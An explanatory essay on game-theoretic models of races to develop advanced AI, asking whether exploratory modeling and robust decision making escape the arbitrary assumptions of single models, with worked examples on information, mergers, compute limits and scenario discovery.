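# Does exploratory modeling avoid the arbitrary assumptions of single AI race models?

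## AI race models and the case for exploratory modeling

An AI race model is a formal model, usually game-theoretic, of companies, research teams or states that trade safety against speed as they compete to develop advanced AI. Researchers use these models to study when competition pushes everyone into cutting corners and what governments or treaties could do about it. In exploratory modeling, analysts run models with unknown inputs under many combinations of assumptions to see what follows from each, instead of seeking one best prediction. This approach appeals to people who study AI races because it might produce policy advice that does not depend on one modeler's guesses. Its critics think it still depends on such guesses and only makes them harder to see.

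### The inputs of a race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early AI race model, illustrates how much the inputs matter. It models n teams, each with some level of skill, that can give up safety for speed. The team with the highest score (skill minus safety) builds its AI first, and a disaster is more likely the less safety that team has kept. Enmity, e, is how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The parameter μ sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the equilibrium chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

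With two teams and μ set to 1, the chance of disaster is one in two at full enmity and zero at half that level. Armstrong and colleagues had no data on which level of enmity is closer to the truth for two AI companies, or for the United States and China, and they didn't claim to. They varied the numbers to see what would happen.

Later models are richer, but many of their key inputs are also set by assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that safety advances at a constant rate fixed in advance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a safety level of 0.85 for a racing country. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the experimenters chose to have an unsafe move advance a player 1.5 steps and a safe move 1 step. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025),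 which models an agreement between states, treats both the probability of catastrophe and the chance that the first state to cheat wins as free parameters.

Past races are a poor source of better estimates for these models' parameters. Economists have modeled patent races for decades, but the loser of a patent race loses money rather than sharing in a catastrophe the winner caused. The nuclear arms race did carry a common danger, but it is little help in estimating how many months an AI laboratory gains by skipping a safety test, because that depends on how people build AI and changes with their methods. Hostility is hard to measure because rivals have reasons to misstate it and because they haven't yet made most of the choices that would reveal it. We can't estimate the probability of disaster from past frequencies because no race to advanced AI has finished.

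Some modelers have tried to make their assumptions less arbitrary by calibrating their models, which means choosing inputs so that a model matches quantities already known. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, splits the pressure to race into several parts and computes the size of each for a calibrated "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress. Calibration helps with quantities that have been recorded, such as spending or the pace of progress, but much less with how a race ends.

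### Prediction and exploration

Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation met the same difficulty in models of war. His *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes two uses of models that people often confuse. In the first, analysts consolidate what they know about a system into a single model and use it to predict what the system will do. In the second, which Bankes named exploratory modeling, they use computer runs as experiments to help them reason about a system when much about it is uncertain.

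Bankes had made the case at more length a year earlier, in a paper for the US Army. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) describes an imaginary combat simulation with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. It grows until it is too unwieldy to use, and work begins at once on its successor. Simulations of nuclear explosions were also enormous, but Bankes argued that they worked because engineers could check their predictions against experiments. Nobody can fight a third world war several times to test a combat model. Without such a check, adding detail makes a model look realistic but does nothing to make it right, and nobody can single out one model as the correct one.

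An unchecked model can still show what follows from its assumptions, and the result sometimes surprises the person who made them. One plausible model in which a popular policy backfires is enough to refute the claim that the policy could never backfire. If a conclusion holds across many models with very different assumptions, it doesn't depend on any one of them.

This is why exploratory modelers work with an ensemble, which is the whole set of futures or models that an analysis runs. A future here means one complete combination of assumptions. An ensemble can vary the numbers inside one model, and it can also include models with different structures. The practice resembles ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which a modeler who trusts a central case changes the inputs slightly to see how much the answer changes. Exploratory modeling need not have a central case, and its main result is the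 map from assumptions to outcomes. In Bankes's view, the policymaker should end up with an argument that people can inspect for themselves, in which model runs supply some of the steps.

### Robust decision making

This way of using models became a full method for making decisions a decade later. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) founded robust decision making (RDM) in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. RDM is a RAND method that uses exploratory modeling to stress-test policies and find where they fail. It is meant for deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes.

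An AI race meets every condition for deep uncertainty. Modelers disagree about whether to treat it as a single contest or as a long series of moves. There is no agreed probability of disaster. A government that would rather risk catastrophe than let its rival win also values outcomes differently from its neighbors. Disagreement alone is enough for deep uncertainty. If one minister is certain that the risk is 1 percent and another is certain that it is 50 percent, they face deep uncertainty together, even if neither feels uncertain.

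The usual way to bring a model to bear on a decision is to predict first and then choose the best response to the prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RDM as the same analysis run "backward". It begins with the policies and asks which futures would break them. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The parties frame the decision. They say what they want to achieve and how they will measure it. In an AI race, a government might want a low chance of disaster and also not to fall behind.
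2. They list the policies open to them (a treaty, say, or a subsidy for safety research) and the uncertainties outside their control. For each uncertain input the analysts set a range, the lowest and highest values that they will let the ensemble contain. One or more models connect policies and uncertainties to results.
3. The analysts run each policy through the ensemble. Lempert and colleagues speak of hundreds to millions of cases.
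4. They score the results, often by regret: how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. If a treaty leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster in a future where the best policy on the list would leave 4 percent, its regret there is 6 percentage points.
5. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails. The name for this search is scenario discovery, and algorithms now do much of it.
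6. They revise the policies to repair the weaknesses, frequently by making them adaptive, so that a rule tightens or lapses when some warning sign appears.
7. They repeat the cycle, with the computer hunting for futures that contradict the conclusions reached so far.

The aim is a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, as judged by people with different values. It may not be the best policy in any of those futures. Analysts also need a robustness measure, a rule that turns a policy's results across many futures into one score. The score might be the share of futures in which the policy is acceptable, or its largest regret.

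Regret scores a policy relative to the best policy on the list, so a policy can have no regret in a future that is terrible whatever anyone does. Adding a better policy to the list may also raise the regret of all the others, even though their own outcomes haven't changed.

### An example: carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In one of the early worked cases, from climate policy, Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidize low-emission technology. Under standard economics, they should do so only if the subsidy corrects a market failure. The likely one is that early buyers help later ones, because prices fall as production grows and because other people can learn from the early buyers' experience. Nobody knew how large these effects were, and the parties to the climate debate held very different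 expectations.

Robalino and Lempert built a model of many simulated producers who choose among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The producers differ in their preferences and in how much they dislike risk, and they ask one another how a new technology has performed. The model had more than 40 parameters, and Robalino and Lempert set ranges for the uncertain ones. To match the historical record, they kept only combinations that reproduced the energy market shares and emissions of 1995 and did not let a new technology spread from 1 to 50 percent of the market in less than 20 years.

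A search algorithm found 1,611 combinations that passed. All of them roughly fit the present, but the emissions they implied for the coming century ranged from about 1 gigaton a year to more than 30.

A statistical analysis of these combinations then picked out the inputs that did most to decide whether low-emission technology would catch on. There were four:

- how far its price falls as production grows;
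- how fast users learn from one another;
- how averse they are to risk;
- how much their preferences differ.

Robalino and Lempert added the damage from climate change as a fifth parameter and compared the policies on a grid of values for these five, holding every other input at its average. So they used the 1,611 combinations to find the parameters that mattered, not to compare the policies.

The comparison covered three policies. The first was a tax that began at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 percent a year, but dropped back to its starting level if the world economy shrank. The second was a subsidy that covered 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology. The subsidy ended for good once the technology had half the market, or if the technology had not reached a fifth of the market after 15 years. The third policy combined the two. The measure of performance was regret, calculated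 from the present value of world economic output from 1995 to 2045.

The tax alone did best in what Robalino and Lempert call the classical limit, where users are much alike, learn little from each other and gain little from larger production. Once these effects were more than negligible, the combined policy generally did better. Subsidies alone were never a good choice. In one set of runs, though, the combined policy did better when users were either very averse to risk or hardly averse at all, and the tax looked better in between.

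Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only at this point. They asked how likely a policymaker would have to think the classical world was before preferring the tax alone, rather than estimating that likelihood themselves. A probability of about one third that the benefits of early adoption matter was enough to favor the combination. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) use the study to illustrate RDM in *Tough enough?*, their philosophical assessment of the method. They single out this map from beliefs to policies as a way for probabilities to inform the choice without a precise forecast.

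Finally, a second search of roughly 5,000 points across the full set of ranges looked for cases in which the tax alone beat the combination. It found a few kinds that the grid had not shown. In some, there was no learning, or very little among users with identical preferences. In others, the cost of energy had no effect on growth. At some other points, the results varied so much from run to run that neither policy was clearly better.

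Robalino and Lempert's work is careful, and they are candid about where they relied on judgment. They concede that their model of how users learn from each other almost certainly represents real networks poorly. They took some ranges from published estimates but list no source for others, including the spread of users' preferences. They also report in a footnote that an earlier version of the model, in which climate damage depended on each year's emissions instead of on the carbon dioxide accumulated in the air, was less favorable to the combined policy.

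### The dispute

Details like these support the oldest objection to exploratory modeling, which is that it moves priors elsewhere instead of removing them. A prior is a judgment, made before the analysis, about what is likely, even if nobody states it as a probability. Critics say that such judgments survive in the choice of ranges, model families (groups of models with the same structure) and the robustness measure. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the related worry that a measure of robustness may implicitly be a probability measure. A second objection is that no model in the ensemble contains unknown unknowns, the possibilities that nobody involved thought of, however many futures the computer runs. A third is that decision-makers may get more information than they can use, and Bankes himself warned of a "deluge of data" from repeated runs. The standard reply is that every analysis rests on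 assumptions and that exploratory modeling at least makes them explicit. Lempert and colleagues point out that building a simulation often forces people to state what they had taken for granted. A critic who thinks a range is too narrow can then widen it, run the models again, and see whether the favored policy still holds up.

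## How far published AI race models disagree

Exploring many sets of assumptions is worthwhile only if relying on a single model can mislead. One way to check is to compare the results of several published AI race models on the same policy questions. The results agree fairly well on some questions. On others, such as whether rivals should know more about each other, one model's results support the opposite policy from another's, usually because of an assumption that can be stated in one line.

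### Teams that choose their safety once

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of the n teams draws its skill at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a fixed safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took. A team with enmity e receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster.

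Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's skill, they all choose the same safety level s. A team that cut its safety by a small amount ε would raise its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

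They repeat the calculation for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. In the table, x is a team's own skill, Δ is the most skilled team's lead over the runner-up, and k is en − e + 1. Safety never goes above 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own skill (private information) | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
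| Everyone's skill (public information) | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

With private information, weak teams take the risks, so the danger is greatest when every team happens to be weak. With public information, a close race is dangerous because the leader lowers its safety until the runner-up would no longer gain by cutting its own to catch up.

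According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases the more teams know, but the paper's formulas don't always support this. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero without information, 33 percent with private information (each team knows only its own capability) and 42 percent with public information (each team knows every team's capability). With enmity at one half and µ at 1, the figures are zero, 56 and 42 percent, so having no information is still safest, but public information is safer than private.

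### Firms that can react to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has only two firms, but each can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. The rate at which disasters then occur, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

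A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. Development costs nothing. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing forever with pacing, in which firms that are level advance exactly as fast as the threshold. They sum up the danger in one number, the effective hazard: the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual one. There are three regions:

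- **Only racing is an equilibrium** if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that races can guarantee itself more than pacing would bring, whatever its rival does.
- **Both racing and pacing are equilibria** from there up to (1 − g)α. The firms would rather pace together, but one that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead for a short spell of safety.
- **Only pacing is an equilibrium** above (1 − g)α. A leader now gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

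In one example from the middle region, a leader facing a determined racer earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it tries pacing and 0.3448 if it races from the start, a small difference that is enough to keep the race going.

The result depends heavily on g, which nobody has measured. Suppose that α is 2, β is 1 and the technology is equally dangerous in every case, with a hazard of 0.3 above the threshold. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and only racing is an equilibrium. At 0.8 of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, and both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing is an equilibrium.

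A higher hazard favors pacing in this model, because a disaster would destroy profits that firms can protect by slowing down together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that the size of the catastrophe does not deter a race. In its model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. It cancels only if each player expects the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back. A government that thinks its own restraint would lower the risk has no reason to accept that assumption.

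### Does it help to know more about rivals?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score (skill minus safety) always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states by adding a parameter m for decisiveness, which is how much a lead in performance counts compared with luck. At m = 0, each state has an equal chance of winning, and as m approaches infinity, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

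In both models, teams that know nothing are at least as safe as teams that know only their own skill. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on m. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous only when m is above about 6.

This is because public information makes states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners when they discover they are close. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners does little to help a state win even a close race, so the first effect is larger.

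Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify and suggest inferring it from how certain the people in a race sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast the remaining work quite well and had become more secretive and more willing to take risks. If decisiveness rises like this during a race, publishing capabilities could help early on but do harm near the end.

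They also offer four historical cases, one for each combination of private or public information with a large or small gap. In the 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, hoping the United States would give up. The Americans could not see the real numbers, believed they were behind and built faster. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This case shows that the mechanism is possible, but the four cases are weak evidence that it is common, because there is only one per combination and the people who chose them already had the model.

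Fudenberg and Koh also favor transparency, but for a different reason. They assume that each firm keeps its latest model internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and that its rival sees only deployed models. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build a lasting lead before its rival responds, and a longer delay before deployment makes that lead larger.

According to the paper's abstract, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, but the full result is narrower. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms won't pace even if they see everything without a lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag, because firms have reason to keep to it without watching each other. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, provided the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff. Joint racing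 also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so disclosure can make pacing possible but doesn't ensure it.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the most open arrangement is also the safest. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its own research added. The paper acknowledges that real open-source releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

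These models use "information" to mean different things. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team learns how strong its rivals are just before making an irreversible choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has departed from its past behavior, and they can respond. Under ideal open source, laboratories receive the research itself. An inspector who reports only whether a laboratory has sped up would give Fudenberg and Koh's firms the information they need without revealing who is ahead. The models therefore conflict partly because they use the word differently. They also disagree in substance, because publishing test scores tells rivals both how strong a laboratory is and whether it has sped up, and the models differ on which of these has the larger effect.

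### More competitors and less compute

The models agree more about the number of competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams raises the risk when teams know nothing or know everything. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that adding firms also raises the risk when firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the cognitive work that people do. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given research effort doesn't depend on how many laboratories there are. If each laboratory brings its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as others join,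 but the total risk still rises in the calibrated cases.

More competition does not always make a race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with private information and enmity at one half, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 percent when µ is 1, but lowers it from 3 to about 1 percent when µ is 5. When µ is 5, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can start a race to the bottom but can also make firms wait too long, because each would like to learn from a rival's experiment before entering. Waiting makes sense only if firms can still learn from a rival's failure, which they cannot do in models that end with the first disaster.

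The models disagree more about limits on compute, the chips and data centers that AI development needs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on the chance of doom once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms, and reverses at a critical market size. Above that size, firms race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. With few firms, extra resources may make the race safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to the opposite of a general cap on compute.

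Slowing down looks far better in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three racing laboratories get through the period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. Each laboratory's spending on safety is fixed in this model, so compute the rule takes from research goes to customers and safety loses nothing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms that are short of resources can take them from safety. The two models give different results on compute largely because of their different assumptions about what a laboratory would cut.

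The calibration doesn't settle the matter, because the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper calls them judgments. The paper also sets the strength of competition at the level that makes racing laboratories put half their compute into research, but no such level exists if the period of rapid progress lasts less than about 13 months. It assumes that delay is beneficial, too. The paper shows that going slower would increase the total risk if the danger came entirely from a system's existence and was constant over time except for reductions from safety research.

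### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If an AI race has this form, a treaty to slow down needs penalties. In a coordination game, such as the stag hunt, each side is content to hold back as long as the other does, so a treaty mainly needs to reassure both sides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the prisoner's dilemma a central tenet of the case for racing, and disputes it partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race too.

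In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive a condition for each case. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

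The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, a country expects to gain 16 by accelerating against a cautious rival, before counting the added danger. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from that danger, c, is less than 16, and a coordination game if it is more.

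Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral", but while it doesn't favor particular numbers, its structure favors acceleration. The cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is accelerating bears c even if it holds back. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium however large c is, and the model can't produce anything like Fudenberg and Koh's third region, where racing stops being an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues list this treatment of c among the assumptions that others might change, along with equal payoffs for both countries and no advantage in coming second.

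*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the two sides a different choice. Each can build superintelligent AI or pause. If both pause, nobody builds it, and the outcome is worth zero. A side that builds alone either wins a prize worth W or causes doom, a loss worth D. If one side pauses, the other prefers to pause too once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + |D|). This threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

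This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, whereas in the RAND model, fear of losing (the gap between A and B) drives countries to accelerate. The results differ because the models define cooperation differently. Two countries that hold back in the RAND model are still in a race that one of them will lose, but in the essay's model, neither side can lose to the other while both pause. The essay's argument is therefore about treaties that stop development altogether, and it would be a mistake to apply it to treaties that only slow development.

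The essay's title also overstates its result, because the race remains a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold. The threshold depends on the ratio of the loss, |D|, to the prize, W, and that ratio is a value judgment. One reader objected in the comments that the prize might be as large as the loss for someone who hopes to control the future or to live much longer, which would put the threshold at 50 percent.

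Letting the game run over time adds another disagreement. In one repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues assume that each round ends without AGI with probability p, and that countries earn something from ordinary progress in the meantime. With the numbers above and c at 10, accelerating brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. Cooperation then holds as long as the baseline pace earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone if p is 0.9, or at least 6 more if p is 0.5. The belief that AGI is near is therefore enough by itself to break the agreement. A slower pace also may not earn more at all, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model greater capability always raises a firm's own profit.

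Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also published by RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry less stable, and conditions for cooperation appear only after Root adds a growing risk of catastrophe. The two RAND models differ even in the actions they allow, since Abraham and colleagues give their countries no option to sabotage.

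The same kind of choice affects what happens when the losing side's AI can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this possibility makes a race more dangerous, because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. In a reply to a comment, the forum essay's author points out that it can make pausing the only equilibrium when doom is likely enough. Only the essay's model lets the sides stay out of the race. Because that option is part of the model's structure, a modeler who varied every number in either model would never find the other's answer.

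### A laboratory race

Some of these disagreements are about how people behave in a race, which experimenters can observe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants online as rival technology companies and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. A player who chose Safe earned 1 unit if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and 2 units in the same two cases, and also advanced faster. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who got furthest won 100 units, or 50 each if the players tied.

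Anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each when the maximum was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. Participants still chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

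The experiment confirmed neither of its preregistered predictions. Unsafe choices were no less common at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The experimenters added the 10 percent group later.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. The clearest finding is that people responded to their rivals. In the fullest specification, the coefficient on a rival's previous Unsafe move is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 for a participant who was level and had just played Safe. The result hardly changes when the experimenters leave out the participant's first move.

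The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player is ahead lowers the log-odds of an Unsafe choice by 0.296 (p = 0.048). Without the control for the first move, the reduction is 0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, a further coefficient of 0.466 more than cancels the reduction, so being ahead did not make them more careful.

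The experiment somewhat favors models in which players react to each other over models in which they choose once. But the experimenters caution that the regressions show only associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of play, and that online participants playing for small stakes may not behave like a company's board or a government.

Similar experiments could narrow other behavioral assumptions. All the participants could see their rival's moves and progress, so hiding these from some pairs would provide evidence on the dispute about information. Using larger groups would test the effect of more competitors. Each player's risk was purely private, so testing whether shared danger deters people would require a setback that hits both players.

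However, experiments of this kind provide no evidence about the technology. The experimenters chose how much faster an Unsafe move was and how likely a setback was, so more participants would not have shown how fast safety research advances or how much a real race depends on luck.

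## What happens when ranges, measures and models are changed

Exploratory modeling is meant for inputs like these, but its advice is about as arbitrary as a single model's if the policy it favors changes with the analyst's ranges, robustness measure or models. Researchers in water and flood management have checked for this by repeating analyses with different choices. The same check takes only a little algebra in a simple AI race model.

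### Merging five teams into two

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams in a race. But in the private-information version of their model, where each team knows only its own skill, merging can raise the chance of disaster when skill matters a lot. The following calculation is not in their paper but uses only their formulas. It compares the chance of disaster before and after five teams merge into two, with enmity held at 0.5.

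With two teams, the chance of disaster is 0.75/µ² as long as µ, the importance of skill, is at least 1.5. With five teams, it is 40.5/µ⁵ as long as µ is at least 3. The two chances are equal when µ³ is 54, or µ is about 3.78. Merging five teams into two lowers the risk below that value and raises it above.

Suppose an analyst doesn't know µ and runs both policies through an ensemble of futures that differ only in µ. The table shows the results for four ways of choosing values of µ. "Uniform" means every value in the range is equally common, and "log-uniform" means there are as many futures between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10. Regret is in percentage points of risk.

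| Values of µ | Futures in which merging lowers the risk | Largest regret of merging | Largest regret of not merging | Average risk if merged | Average risk if not merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4, uniform | 94% | 0.7 | 27 | 33% | 46% |
| 0 to 10, uniform | 38% | 1.7 | 27 | 14% | 19% |
| 4 to 10, uniform | 0% | 1.7 | 0 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 to 10, log-uniform | 79% | 1.7 | 27 | 49% | 57% |

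When µ ranges from 0 to 10, the recommendation depends on the robustness measure. Leaving the five teams alone is better in most futures, but merging does little harm in those futures. The regret from merging is at most 1.7 points, when µ is near 5.1, while the regret from not merging reaches 27 points when µ is near 1.75. An analyst who counts futures would therefore advise against the merger, and one who minimizes the largest regret would recommend it, although both use the same model and runs.

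Many RDM studies use another measure, the share of futures in which a policy's result is acceptable. Which policy does better then depends on what counts as acceptable. If the limit is a 10 percent chance of disaster, merging is acceptable in 73 percent of futures with µ between 0 and 10, and leaving the teams alone in 67 percent. If the limit is 1 percent, merging is acceptable in 13 percent and leaving the teams alone in 47 percent. The two policies switch order at a limit of about 5 percent. Judging each policy by its worst result doesn't separate them, because disaster is almost certain under both when µ is close to zero.

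The share of futures that favors the merger varies from 94 percent to zero depending on the range. The largest regrets are the same on any range that contains both 1.75 and 5.1, so raising the upper limit from 10 to 20 doesn't change them, although it halves the share of futures that favors merging. They do change on a range from 4 to 10, which leaves out every future in which merging helps. The threshold of 3.78 is the same on any range that contains it, but an analyst who looked only between 4 and 10 wouldn't learn that it exists.

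A defender of exploratory modeling can fairly reply that the threshold is the result to report. It tells a minister what to believe about µ before opposing a merger, much as Robalino and Lempert's map told policymakers what to believe before preferring a carbon tax alone. The statement that merging helps in 38 percent of futures is mostly information about the analyst's range. (Whether such a share is a probability is a separate question.)

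The threshold is easy to report here because only one input varies. It is about 2.17 if enmity is 0.25 and about 7.31 if enmity is 1, so if enmity is also uncertain, the boundary is a curve, which an analyst can still plot. With fifty uncertain inputs, analysts can't plot the boundary and rely on an algorithm to find a description short enough to use.

### Finding the futures in which a policy fails

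The most common algorithm for scenario discovery is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a "box", a set of upper and lower limits on a few inputs, inside which failures are common. Analysts judge a box by its density, the share of futures inside it that are failures, and by its coverage, the share of all failures that lie inside it. The method works like this:

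1. The analyst runs a policy through the ensemble and marks each future as a failure or a success.
2. The algorithm starts with a box that contains every future.
3. It tries slicing a thin layer, often 5 percent of the remaining futures, off each end of each input's range. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest density.
4. It repeats this until few futures remain. The outcome is a series of shrinking boxes, in which density tends to rise while coverage falls.
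5. It may then push some sides of a box outward again if that raises the density.
6. The analyst picks a box from the series, weighing density and coverage against the number of inputs that the description needs.
7. To look for another group of failures, the analyst removes the futures in that box and starts again.

In a two-input example based on the merger, µ varies evenly between 0 and 10 and enmity between 0.25 and 1. A future counts as a failure if merging raises the risk, which happens in about 53 percent of futures. The box "µ above 5" has a density of 90 percent and a coverage of 85 percent. Adding "enmity below 0.75" raises the density to 99 percent but cuts the coverage to 62 percent. Neither box is exact, because the real boundary slopes and a box's sides run parallel to the axes. Extending the range of µ to 20 raises the density of the box "µ above 5" to 97 percent and its coverage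 to 95 percent, though the model and the box are the same.

Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, used PRIM on a much larger problem, flood protection along the lower Po in northern Italy. They simulated 4,500 floods and searched 59 inputs, including the water level at which each of 52 levee stretches would break. They counted a flood as a failure for a protected area if its damage there was in the worst quarter for that area. In each of the five areas that flooded, the algorithm needed at most four of the 59 inputs. One was always a parameter of the formula that converts water depth into damage. The others were the breaking levels of one or two levees and, in one area, the volume of the flood. This result is useful to an engineer deciding which levees to reinforce.

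With so many inputs, though, some of the limits can be accidents of the sample. Fifty-nine inputs give 118 possible first cuts. A cut that removes 5 percent of the runs takes away 225 of them, and about 56 of those would be failures if the input had no effect. By luck alone, the best of 118 irrelevant cuts would remove only about 40 failures and would therefore appear to improve the box. A cut on an input with a strong effect removes far fewer failures than that, so the first few limits are usually dependable. As the box shrinks, fewer runs remain and earlier cuts have already captured the strong effects, so more of the cuts are due to luck. Each cut also depends on the ones before it, so a new sample that changes one early cut can lead to a different box. This is particularly likely if two inputs are closely related, like the peak and volume of a flood, and either can replace the other.

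To guard against chance results, analysts can run PRIM on many random subsets of the runs and keep only the limits that recur. They can also add runs inside the box to check its density. But every subset comes from the same ranges, so a limit can recur each time and still depend on where the analyst set those ranges.

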